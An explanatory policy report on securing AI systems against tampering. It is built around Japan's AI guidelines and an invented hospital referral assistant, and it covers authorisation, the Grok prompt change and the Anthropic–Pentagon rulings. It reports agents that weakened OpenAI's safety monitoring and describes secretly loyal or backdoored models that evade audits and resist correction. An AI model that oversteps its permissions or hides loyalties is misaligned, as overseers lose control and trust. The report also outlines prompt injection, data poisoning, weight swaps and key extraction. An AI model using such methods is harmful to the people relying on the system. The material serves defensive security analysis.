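# Protecting AI Systems from Tampering That Changes or Stops Their Behaviour

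## What the duty says and the terms it uses

Japan's government asks every business that develops, provides or uses artificial intelligence (AI) to keep it secure, in order to "prevent the behaviors of AI from being unintentionally altered or stopped by unauthorized manipulations". This wording is from version 1.2 of the *AI Guidelines for Business*, dated 31 March 2026. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) publish the guidelines jointly as soft law, meaning official guidance that carries no penalty of its own.

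Computer security has long dealt with tampering. Someone who breaks into a payroll system can change the figures or shut it down, and its owners protect it with passwords, permissions and logs. AI systems need the same protections but also have weak points of their own. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report addressed to US policymakers, contrasts advanced AI models with ordinary software, which programmers write as explicit instructions. These models learn their behaviour from enormous amounts of data, so an attacker who slips bad examples into that data can change a model without touching any code, and nobody can find the change by reading the program. Many models also take instructions in everyday language, so a stranger who gets a sentence into a model's input may be able to redirect it.

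### The sentence in Japanese and in English

The ministries label their English text a provisional translation and refer readers to the original for accuracy. That advice matters for the phrase "unintentionally altered", which in English suggests that whoever altered the system did not mean to. On that reading, the duty would cover accidental damage to an AI system but not deliberate damage, which would be a strange rule for security.

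The original, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), does not have this problem. It refers to 意図せぬ変更又は停止 (*ito senu henkō mata wa teishi*), "an unintended change or stop", in the AI's behaviour that arises through 不正操作 (*fusei sōsa*), improper or unauthorised operation. "Unintended" modifies the change and the stop, and means that the people responsible for the system did not intend them, whatever the attacker intended.

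The grammar alone doesn't show who those people are, but a provision a few lines further down nearly does. There the ministries warn that minute alterations to the data a model works on can lead to 関連するステークホルダーの意図しない判断, which reads most naturally as judgments that the relevant stakeholders do not intend. By the ministries' definition, these stakeholders include developers, providers, business users and people who use AI outside business. The provisional English also reverses this phrase, translating it as "unintended decisions by relevant stakeholders", as if the stakeholders were making the decisions.

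MIC's companion document from the same month, *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), in English the *Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI*, also focuses on deliberate attacks. It covers two at length: prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and denial of service, in which an attacker makes a system stop, slow down or become too costly to run. A closer English version of the duty would therefore be "ensure security so that unauthorised manipulation causes no unintended change or stop in the AI's behaviour".

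That version depends on four words. "Unauthorised" separates an attacker's change from an engineer's, though the change seldom shows which it is. MIC and METI expect developers to go on training and adjusting a model after its release, so answers that shift overnight may be the work of an intruder or the result of a scheduled update. "Altered" covers any such shift, whether someone has changed the model or only the text it reads. "Stopped" can describe a harm or a remedy, depending on who orders the stop, because under the same guidelines people should be able to control AI when they need to, and that must include halting it. "Ensured" goes further than the ministries do, since they ask only for reasonable measures by the technical standard of the day and concede that vulnerabilities never disappear altogether.

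### The hospital assistant

An invented example helps explain the terms. A hospital receives more referral letters from outside clinics than its staff can read on the day they arrive. It buys an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The assistant reads each letter, compares it with the hospital's referral criteria and gives it an urgency rank. Clinicians work through the letters in that order and can overrule the rank.

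The three businesses involved match the three roles in the Japanese guidelines. The developer trained the language model and sells access to it. The provider turned the model into a service by writing the assistant's instructions, connecting it to the hospital's records and designing the screen on which staff see the queue. The hospital is the business user, and the clinicians act on its behalf. The duty applies to all three, and it covers public as well as private hospitals because MIC and METI include public institutions. One organisation can hold several roles, so a hospital whose own computing department built the service on a bought model would be both provider and user. Patients belong to a separate group, people who benefit from AI or suffer from it without using it in business. They have no duties, but the hospital should try to spare them unexpected disadvantages.

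The people who write the referral letters have no contract with the developer or the provider, and most have never seen the assistant, yet their words go straight into it. The guidelines exclude "data providers". The English translation is again narrower than the original, mentioning only data from which AI learns. The Japanese text of MIC and METI covers data for learning and for use (学習及び利用に用いるデータ), which would seem to include a referral letter. On that reading, the business that receives the letter is responsible for handling it. If the letter contains a planted instruction, the hospital and its suppliers cannot argue that the sender was responsible for keeping it out.

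MIC outlines how a typical system of this kind produces an answer. The input first passes through a guardrail, a filter that looks for illegitimate instructions. An orchestrator, the software that runs the workflow, then fetches whatever else the model needs from document stores and outside systems and sends it to the model with the input. The model's reply passes through the guardrail again before reaching the user. Here, an AI system consists of the model and its instructions, reference documents, tools, software and hardware, and a person with the right access could tamper with any of them.

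| Part | In the hospital assistant | An example of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text from which the model learned, and old referral letters that the provider used to tune it | Someone plants letters that teach the model to favour one clinic |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds | Someone swaps the file for a doctored copy |
| System prompt | The provider's standing instructions, which the model receives before any letter | Someone with a stolen login deletes the line about chest pain |
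| Reference documents | The hospital's referral criteria | Someone edits the threshold for "urgent" |
| Tools | The connections through which the assistant looks up records and writes to the queue | Someone redirects the look-up to false records |
| Hardware | The servers on which the model runs | Someone shuts them down or installs altered software on them |

The letter is missing from the table because it is an input to the system and not a part of it. This distinction affects the scope of the duty, because the business guidelines aim to protect the AI's behaviour, while MIC's technical guidelines restate the aim as protecting the AI system. Protecting one usually protects the other, but not always. A hidden instruction in a letter alters the ranking while all six parts of the system stay unchanged. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present,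 changes the weights from the day someone plants it, but the ranking may look normal for months. To catch both problems, a hospital has to check its files and its rankings.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means keeping things secret from people who should not have them, integrity means preventing unauthorised changes to them, and availability means that they work when needed. Banerjee and Aarne apply these aims to AI. Confidentiality covers the model's weights, its training data, and users' inputs and the model's outputs, and they give theft of the weights as an example of a threat. Integrity is a guarantee that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the computers that train and run the model, and a backdoor in an advanced model would breach it. Availability is reliable service with little downtime,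 which an attacker could disrupt by flooding a data centre with traffic.

Their list for integrity suits a company that trains models, but it is too short for the hospital because it leaves out the system prompt and the reference documents. The developer never handles the referral criteria, and an edit to them can move a patient down the queue just as an edit to the weights can.

In the Japanese duty, "altered" describes a failure of integrity and "stopped" a failure of availability. The sentence does not mention confidentiality, although MIC and METI ask for all three directly beneath it, and MIC adds leaks of confidential information when it restates the aim. Confidentiality matters here because leaked secrets can help people tamper. MIC advises providers not to write an API key, the password with which one program calls another, into the system prompt, and its list of attacks includes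 getting a model to reveal that prompt. It also describes an attack in which someone sends masses of requests under one key until the usage limit runs out and the service stops. If the hospital's system prompt contained such a key, an attacker could combine the two attacks to stop the system, leaving nobody able to rank the queue.

How much attention each aim needs is debatable. Banerjee and Aarne think that integrity is neglected and that the market serves availability well, because an outage loses the seller revenue and customers. That is plausible for large AI companies but less reassuring for the hospital, because the provider's losses do not include the patients' lost time. MIC's main concerns are denial of service and prompt injection, which it considers comparatively likely because an attacker can attempt either just by entering a prompt.

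### Threat, vulnerability and control

In security, a threat is a person or event that could do harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that could allow the harm, and a control is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. In the hospital, one threat is someone writing a letter who wants a patient seen sooner than the case warrants. The vulnerability is that the language model receives the letter and the provider's instructions as one run of text, and may treat a sentence in the letter as an instruction. One control is a filter that checks letters for such sentences. Another is to let the assistant reorder the queue but never delete anything from it, which limits the damage from a successful attack.

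Which threats are worth spending money on depends on their risk. MIC quotes the US standards institute NIST, which defines risk in terms of how bad the consequences of an event would be and how likely it is to happen. The same weakness can therefore matter a great deal in one system and hardly at all in another. A chatbot that answers questions about the canteen menu may be just as easy to fool as the referral assistant, but the hospital can reasonably leave that weakness unfixed.

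"Control" also has two other meanings in this literature. MIC and METI use "controllability" to mean people's ability to monitor an AI system and intervene. Banerjee and Aarne use "AI control" more narrowly to mean watching a model in operation and blocking harmful acts, because nobody can be certain that the model is sound.

### Security, safety and robustness

Security concerns harm that someone does to the system, while safety concerns harm that the system does. For MIC and METI, safety harm means damage to people's lives, bodies, minds and property, and to the environment. The ministries list robustness as one component of safety. It means that the system keeps performing well under varied conditions and that irrelevant events do not cause gross errors.

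Suppose an AI assistant ranks a hospital's patients using letters from clinics, and it puts a patient with early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the bottom of the queue. The patient is in the same danger whatever the cause, but the cause determines what kind of problem the hospital has. If another clinic has been hiding an instruction in its letters to rank its own patients first, the problem is security. If nobody has interfered and the assistant misjudged a clearly written letter, the problem is safety. If the assistant handles typed letters well but misjudged this one because it was handwritten and poorly scanned, the problem is robustness.

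The remedies differ, though. Better training on scanned letters may fix the problem with handwriting, because handwriting does not change in response to the training, but the clinic can rewrite its hidden line next week. MIC makes a related point about safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This training also makes the model more resistant to malicious instructions, but an attacker may phrase things more cunningly than any ordinary user would, so the defence may need to be stronger and have more layers.

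Official terms do not always separate safety from security. Japan AISI, the AI Safety Institute that the Japanese government set up in 2024, uses "AI safety" to cover six elements: a human-centred approach, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. An evaluation of "AI safety" in Japan may therefore include tests against attackers as well as checks for accidents.

Mistakes by insiders are harder to classify. MIC notes that wrong settings and other human errors deserve attention as well as malicious attacks. A hospital technician who overwrites the referral criteria with last year's version changes the assistant's behaviour in a way nobody intended. Whether that is an unauthorised manipulation depends on what the technician had permission to change.

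## When a manipulation counts as unauthorised

The technician who loaded last year's referral criteria had a working login and meant no harm, but the change was still unauthorised if the hospital hadn't agreed to it. From here on, "authority" means permission that someone has granted for a particular change through an agreed procedure.

An agreed procedure is one that the parties settled beforehand, such as a contract clause or a hospital rule that a senior clinician signs off each new edition of the criteria. The words "particular change" mean that permission for one change does not cover others. If the clinician signed off this year's criteria, the technician had permission to load only this year's file, so loading the old one was unauthorised, even if it was an accident. If the hospital lets technicians choose the file themselves, loading the old one was still a mistake, but it was authorised.

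MIC is concerned with human error as well as attacks, so a mistake can be a security matter even if nobody acted in bad faith. The word "unauthorised" may sound harsh for such a mistake, and the Japanese term 不正操作 suggests wrongdoing even more strongly.

### Access, intention and permission

Technical access is the ability to make a change, which is separate from permission to make it. An engineer may hold a master password for emergency repairs but not be allowed to use it on an ordinary day. A senior clinician may be entitled to approve a new threshold for "urgent" without knowing how to edit the file.

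Whether a change was authorised is separate from whether its effects were intended, because the people responsible for a system can approve a change that has effects they didn't want, or want the effects of a change that nobody approved.

| | The people responsible wanted the effect | They did not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The hospital approves a lower threshold for chest pain and the provider enters it. Chest-pain letters move up the queue. | The provider installs a new version of the model after the agreed tests. It ranks handwritten letters too low. |
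| Unauthorised | An engineer at the provider sees that the system prompt misspells "sepsis" and corrects it without the required review. Sepsis letters move up. | Someone with a stolen login deletes the line about chest pain. Chest-pain letters sink. |

A technician who uses the wrong file is in the same category as a thief. The difference matters for discipline and for the police, but patients wait just as long in either case.

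The faulty update is in the authorised row. OpenAI released one in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Nobody had tampered with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to the previous version. MIC doesn't name faulty updates among its threats, though it suggests that businesses review their protective measures when the underlying model changes or learns something new.

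Read strictly, the Japanese duty covers only unauthorised acts that have unwanted effects. A hospital also has reason to care about well-meant corrections made without authorisation, because if one engineer can bypass review to make a good edit, another can do so to make a harmful one.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company reversed the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had violated its "internal policies and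 core values" and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompt changes.

Violating xAI's values and bypassing its review are separate complaints. If the reviewers had approved the same line, it would still have violated xAI's values, but it would have been a bad company decision rather than tampering. Fixing a comma without review would have been unauthorised even though it would not have violated those values. The person's seniority makes no difference, provided the review rule applied to everyone.

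IT-Online reported that xAI planned three remedies. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers.

Only the added checks directly address authorisation, since they enforce a rule that employees could previously ignore. Publication helps outsiders spot a strange line, but they can't tell whether anyone approved it unless xAI also publishes the approvals. The monitoring team would be just as useful against a faulty update.

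All of this rests on xAI's own account. The company didn't disclose who made the change, as Neowin noted, or what happened to the staff involved. A company in that position has an obvious motive to call an embarrassing change unauthorised afterwards. A sceptic can at least use the definition to ask for the written review rule and the log showing that someone bypassed it.

### Stolen logins and overreaching agents

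An attacker who uses a clinician's stolen password is harder to detect than one who breaks in. The system accepts the password and logs the change under the clinician's name, so the record shows an authorised user making a permitted change.

The password is only evidence of permission, though. The hospital gave permission to the clinician, and someone who gets hold of the clinician's lost phone doesn't gain it. An insider using their own login may also lack permission for a particular change. So a hospital can't rely on the access log alone to find unauthorised changes. It has to compare the log with a separate record of the changes it approved. Requiring a second person to approve each change would stop a thief who has only one password.

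The same reasoning covers a clinic that hides an instruction in a referral letter, because permission to send letters does not include permission to set the ranking rules.

Software agents can also go beyond their permission. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An instruction to finish a task covers only the steps that the procedure allows for that task, so weakening a control needs separate approval.

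### Models that anyone may change

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues note that people who have the weights can switch off any filter that comes with the model and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training it further on their own examples. Thousands of published text models exist in versions that someone has fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Developers also can't recall downloaded copies. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it can't withdraw the copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

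Casper and colleagues call harmful changes of this kind "tampering", even when people make them to their own copies. Under the definition here, most such changes to one's own copy are authorised, because a developer who publishes weights under a licence that allows modification has given every holder permission to change their copy. Removing a model's safeguards may be dangerous, and some uses of the modified model are crimes, but the holder hasn't interfered with anyone else's system.

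Authority to alter one copy of a model doesn't extend to other copies. If the hospital's provider builds the referral assistant on a downloaded model, the provider's and the hospital's procedures govern that copy. An outsider who alters it is acting without authorisation, even if anyone can download the original model.

A harder case arises earlier in the supply chain. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which makes it easier for one person to introduce a backdoor. Suppose someone modifies their own copy, as they are entitled to, and then passes it off as the original. If the provider approves the original but installs the modified file, the installation is unauthorised even though the modification was authorised, because the provider approved a different model.

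### A supplier's power over a model in use

Suppliers, as well as outsiders, may be able to change or stop a model that a customer depends on, and a government may order a supplier to do so. In 2026, a dispute of this sort between the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went before two courts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's terms, which barred the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production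 Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in March he applied the label under two statutes.

As part of the department's case, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the department, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces unsure what they can rely on.

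Anthropic answered that it had no such power. According to evidence that the government didn't rebut, the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and can't see what the department types into it. A deployed Claude model stays as it is until a newly trained one replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. Anthropic had also told the department that it had no objection to the operation.

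The department's argument then changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer government lawyers described the threat as a "poisoned" future version.

On 27 August the California court set aside the label that rested on the older statute. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge read this to mean covert acts, not openly insisting on contract terms. She noted that many suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and concluded that the department had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

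The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's other supply chain risk label for Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 statute behind the label covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the matter depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the claim that Anthropic had no "kill switch" by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't make do with AI systems "trapped in amber".

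Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that under the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply chain risk just because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing.

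Neither court had to decide whether anyone had made an unauthorised change, but the definition is fairly clear. A new version of Claude is an authorised change if Anthropic discloses its restrictions and the department tests and accepts it, even if the department dislikes the restrictions. A version with a hidden restriction would be unauthorised, because the department would have approved a different product from the one it received.

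That makes hidden behaviour in updates the department's stronger worry. It applies to other developers too, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The D.C. majority was dealing with dependence, and a customer can have good reason to avoid depending on a supplier even if that supplier has never tampered with anything.

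The hospital is more exposed than the department in one respect, because it buys access to a model that runs on the developer's servers. The developer can replace or withdraw the model at any time, but whether it is entitled to do so without notice depends on the contract.

### Why authority lies in procedure

The following is an argument against a simpler account, in which certain people, such as the hospital's director or the developer's chief engineer, just have authority over the system.

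1. An edit doesn't show whether anyone permitted it. If the line about chest pain disappears, the remaining text is the same whether a thief or a review panel removed it. What makes the removal unauthorised must therefore be something about how it came about.
2. The identity of the person isn't enough. The same engineer may have permission to edit the system prompt but not the referral criteria, and loses both permissions on leaving the company.
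3. A good motive isn't enough. The engineer who corrected "sepsis" had one, and colleagues can't inspect motives when deciding whether to let a change through.
4. Good results aren't enough, because they appear only after the change, when patients are already living with it.
5. A procedure avoids these problems. Before the change takes effect, other people can check who asked for it, who approved it and whether it matches what they approved.
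6. So authority over a change lies in the procedure, and people have it only through the roles that the procedure gives them.

The last step is the weak one. Procedures may be only good evidence of authority, as a password is, and the authority itself may belong to the director, whose wishes the paperwork records.

The California ruling is a point against that. Hegseth held the office that can exclude a supplier, but the statute required him first to find, with reasons, that no less intrusive measure would do, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. The judge found only boilerplate on this, and held that the missing steps, along with the department's failure to meet the statute's definition, made the designation unlawful.

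The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving. Anthropic complained that the department had skipped the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires. The majority replied that any error was harmless, because the company had presented its case afterwards and Hegseth had rejected it. The judges cared more about whether notice would have changed the outcome than about strict compliance with the procedure.

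For the referral assistant, the strict view seems better, since reviewing an edit to a prompt takes little time and nobody can be sure beforehand which edits are harmless. Emergencies don't need an exception, because the procedure can authorise any clinician on duty in advance to switch the assistant off.

Somebody has to adopt a procedure, and if each one needed an earlier one to approve it, the chain would never end. In practice it ends in a law or in an agreement between people, such as the contract that the hospital, the provider and the developer sign. So people do create authority, but by agreeing on rules beforehand rather than by giving orders at the time.

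A more troubling objection is that someone can take control of the approval procedure. Suppose the provider's owner replaces the reviewers with people who approve anything, then has them approve a line favouring a friend's clinic. All the required signatures are there, so the change looks authorised.

A manipulation approved by captured approvers is often still unauthorised, because capture tends to break some other rule. The hospital's contract may require the hospital's consent to any new ranking rule, or bar reviewers with a personal interest. Such checks work best when the approvers have different employers. Courts can also examine how an approval was made. In the California case, Michael provided the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations gave that job to a different under secretary. Most of the supporting papers were written after Hegseth had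 announced the result.

But if the owner has also persuaded the hospital's approvers, and everyone has followed the rules, the change is authorised even though it is wrong. Any objection then has to be based on medical ethics or patients' rights. This is a drawback of the definition, but a broader one would be worse. If "unauthorised" covered every bad decision, anyone who disliked a change could call it tampering and claim the right to undo it.

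Rightful controllers can also disagree. The developer may want to retire an old model and the provider may want to adopt the new one, while the hospital's clinicians prefer the old one because they know its mistakes. A good contract divides the decisions among them. For example, the developer might choose which models it sells, subject to a notice period, while the provider decides when to switch and the hospital controls the ranking rules and can stop the assistant at any time.

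If the contract doesn't cover the point, the definition gives no answer because there is no agreed procedure to consult. Keeping the last version that everyone accepted is a sensible stopgap, but it should have an end date because it favours whoever preferred the old version and the D.C. majority's remark about amber applies to it.

Anthropic and the department could end their arrangement. The company had repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the department's systems, and nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier. A hospital that relies on its assistant to get through the morning's letters can't leave so easily, which is a reason to settle who decides before it signs a contract.

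## Who might tamper with an AI system, and with what access

A contract can specify who may change the hospital's assistant, but it won't stop people who never signed it or who intend to break it. To protect the assistant from them, the hospital needs a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, what access they have and what they want.

Without a threat model, which sets out who might attack a system and with what access, calling the system secure means very little. A provider could correctly call the assistant secure because outsiders can't guess its passwords, but any clinic could still change the ranking by slipping a sentence into a letter. RAND, a US research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that companies can reach very different views of how much security is enough unless they share a way of matching defences to attackers. Strength in one place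 also doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, an attacker with a $180 USB cable can take over a computer remotely, however good its passwords are.

### Five kinds of access

Access to an AI system ranges from sending it text, which almost anybody can do, to handling the machines it runs on.

Every clinic that refers patients to the hospital can add text to the model's input through its referral letters. The clinic needs no password, and if one attempt at tampering fails, it can try again in the next letter.

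Contributing training data can be nearly as easy. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the language model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and users could then get round its safeguards. People who poison public data can't control whether their text survives the developer's filters or has the effect they want. The private data that developers use to refine a model is harder to reach, but an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Some developers also train on users' ratings, so outsiders could coax bad answers out of a model and then rate them highly. The hospital's provider tuned its model on old referral letters, so the clinics that wrote them had a way to tamper with the model years ago without knowing it.

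Someone with a credential, such as a login or an API key, can change the system prompt or the referral criteria without changing the model itself. RAND lists several ways to get one, such as tricking an employee, guessing a weak password, finding an exposed key, or turning a minor permission into a greater one.

Write access to the stored weights is rarer but more dangerous, because an attacker who replaces the file changes the model for every customer served from it. Banerjee and Aarne think developers would soon notice crude damage, such as random noise in the weights, by comparing them with saved copies. They worry more about a complete, well-made substitute. The same concern arises when companies let outside evaluators examine their models, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) studied for RUSI, a British defence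 think tank. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises the report's warning that someone with write access could corrupt a model permanently without triggering an alarm. Even limited access helps an attacker map the system.

Finally, some people share the hardware or can touch it, such as another customer on the same server or a technician in the data centre. They might plant a device, pick up signals that leak from the equipment, or cut the power. Chips with built-in protection don't necessarily help, because their commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for companies that expect attacks by powerful states.

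This order reflects how hard each kind of access is to get, which doesn't always match how much harm it allows. A technician who can unplug a server may not know how to plant a backdoor, while a clinic that can only send a letter can delay care for a seriously ill patient. Attackers can also use one kind of access to gain another that is harder to get. For example, someone whose letter gets the assistant to reveal a key in its system prompt now has a credential.

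### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model by their aim. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example less capable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged referral assistant would rank all letters badly, whereas a subverted one might rank them well except for those involving a particular clinic.

Sabotage is easier to detect because a weaker model does worse on ordinary tests. It can also blur the line between "altered" and "stopped" in the Japanese duty. If someone slows the model so much that the morning's letters are still waiting in the evening, the hospital has lost the service even though the assistant is still running.

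An attacker can subvert a model in several ways. They might give it a political bias, which evaluators can find by asking many political questions because the bias shows up consistently. Removing the bias is harder, partly because developers can't easily trace it to particular training examples and partly because people disagree about what neutral answers would be. A backdoor is harder to find than a bias because evaluators may never test the input that triggers it. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally in tests but fails to engage any target with a certain marking. They consider the worst long-term threat to be a hidden loyalty, where the model pursues an attacker's interests in many situations without needing a trigger.

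### Hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty if its outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the "principal". It might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model.

A model that reliably favours one party and conceals it does the same damage whether or not it feels any attachment. The definition of secret loyalty doesn't require the continuity of a human life, though one reader of Banerjee's essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) objected that loyalty is hard to apply to language models because they lack that continuity.

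Researchers have already built simple versions of secretly loyal models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained openly available Qwen models to favour a principal under specific conditions. With a realistic amount of help, auditors who could only question the models and read their answers couldn't tell them from normal ones. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty.

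The same article reports that in July 2025, users found xAI's Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said that it hadn't intended this, and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody had tampered with Grok, but the case shows what undisclosed favouritism can look like in a commercial product.

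Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the attacker can train the intended loyalty into the model without broader side effects, the model can hide it, and the model is capable and widely used enough to act on it. He thinks the training is already feasible or nearly so, but expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do AI research, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. The loyalty would also have to survive any later training, so the attacker would need to make the model resist correction.

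Banerjee still considers secret loyalties easier to defend against than AI systems that develop bad goals by themselves, and gives several reasons:

- There are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, or 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included, so auditors can test for loyalty to each by name. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that such tests would need to be very realistic, since plain questioning failed.
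- One attacker is unlikely to reach every AI company, so customers can have models from different companies check each other. Banerjee admits that this fails if one company pulls far ahead, which he thinks more likely than not.
- An attacker would probably have to give an AI research assistant its instructions in plain language, so companies can watch the staff's messages. However, his likeliest culprits include senior executives, who by his own account can bypass monitoring.

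The last point seems the most serious, because it concerns who runs the defences.

### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker and estimate how likely each is to act.

| Attacker | Motive | Likely access | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Military or political advantage | Break-ins, recruited staff, compromised suppliers | Most likely |
| Insiders | Ideology, a grievance, or recruitment by a foreign service | Their own permissions | Moderately likely |
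| Terrorist groups | Spreading their cause or damaging military systems | Poisoning public data | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than a state to succeed |
| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that arose in training and that the developer didn't intend | Permissions they hold for their work | Not yet capable, but perhaps soon |

Insiders include executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers attract less attention, and they work directly with training data and model weights.

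The estimate for AI agents already looks dated. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring in 2026 did far less than corrupt a successor model, but they were working around a control from the inside. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that organisations haven't adapted their insider-risk programmes to AI models. It uses a definition of insider risk from US policy that covers people who do harm with authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agent wouldn't need malice to qualify. But it isn't clear that the threat of prison, which may deter a human insider, would deter a model.

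Criminals are relevant to the Japanese duty because it covers stopping an AI system as well as changing its behaviour, and ransomware can stop one. RAND describes how the WannaCry ransomware attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in health care. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals because tampering with a model earns less than ransomware or data theft. That makes sense for their subject, which is subversion of the most advanced models.

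### RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for protecting model weights, drawing on interviews with about thirty experts. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
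| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND thought no company could yet reach SL5. The experts agreed only about the lower levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

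AI companies have since used the levels as a reference point. Google DeepMind, for instance, ties its own security levels to RAND's goals and principles but not to the specific measures, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes.

The levels deal only with theft, copying and imitation of the weights. RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection, and said that integrity and availability needed work of their own. Some of its measures would help against tampering too, such as requiring several people to approve sensitive actions and comparing systems with a known clean version. But three features of the scheme don't carry over:

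- A thief has to move an enormous file out of the building, so RAND limits how fast data can leave. Someone who tampers may need to get only a little data in. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.
- RAND sees no point in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. If the hospital's provider runs such a model, nobody needs to steal it, but an attacker could still alter the provider's copy.
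- At SL5, security takes strong priority over availability. That is a reasonable way to protect a secret, but a hospital may be harmed more by losing the assistant for a day than by a leak of its weights.

Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent scheme for integrity. Work since RAND's report has filled part of the gap, mostly for the most capable attackers. Thiergart and colleagues' draft, dated March 2026, aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability together. They plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They would isolate outside data until software and people had checked it for attacks, but they concede that the best available checks can't stop a sophisticated attacker. They leave specific measures against misaligned AI to later versions.

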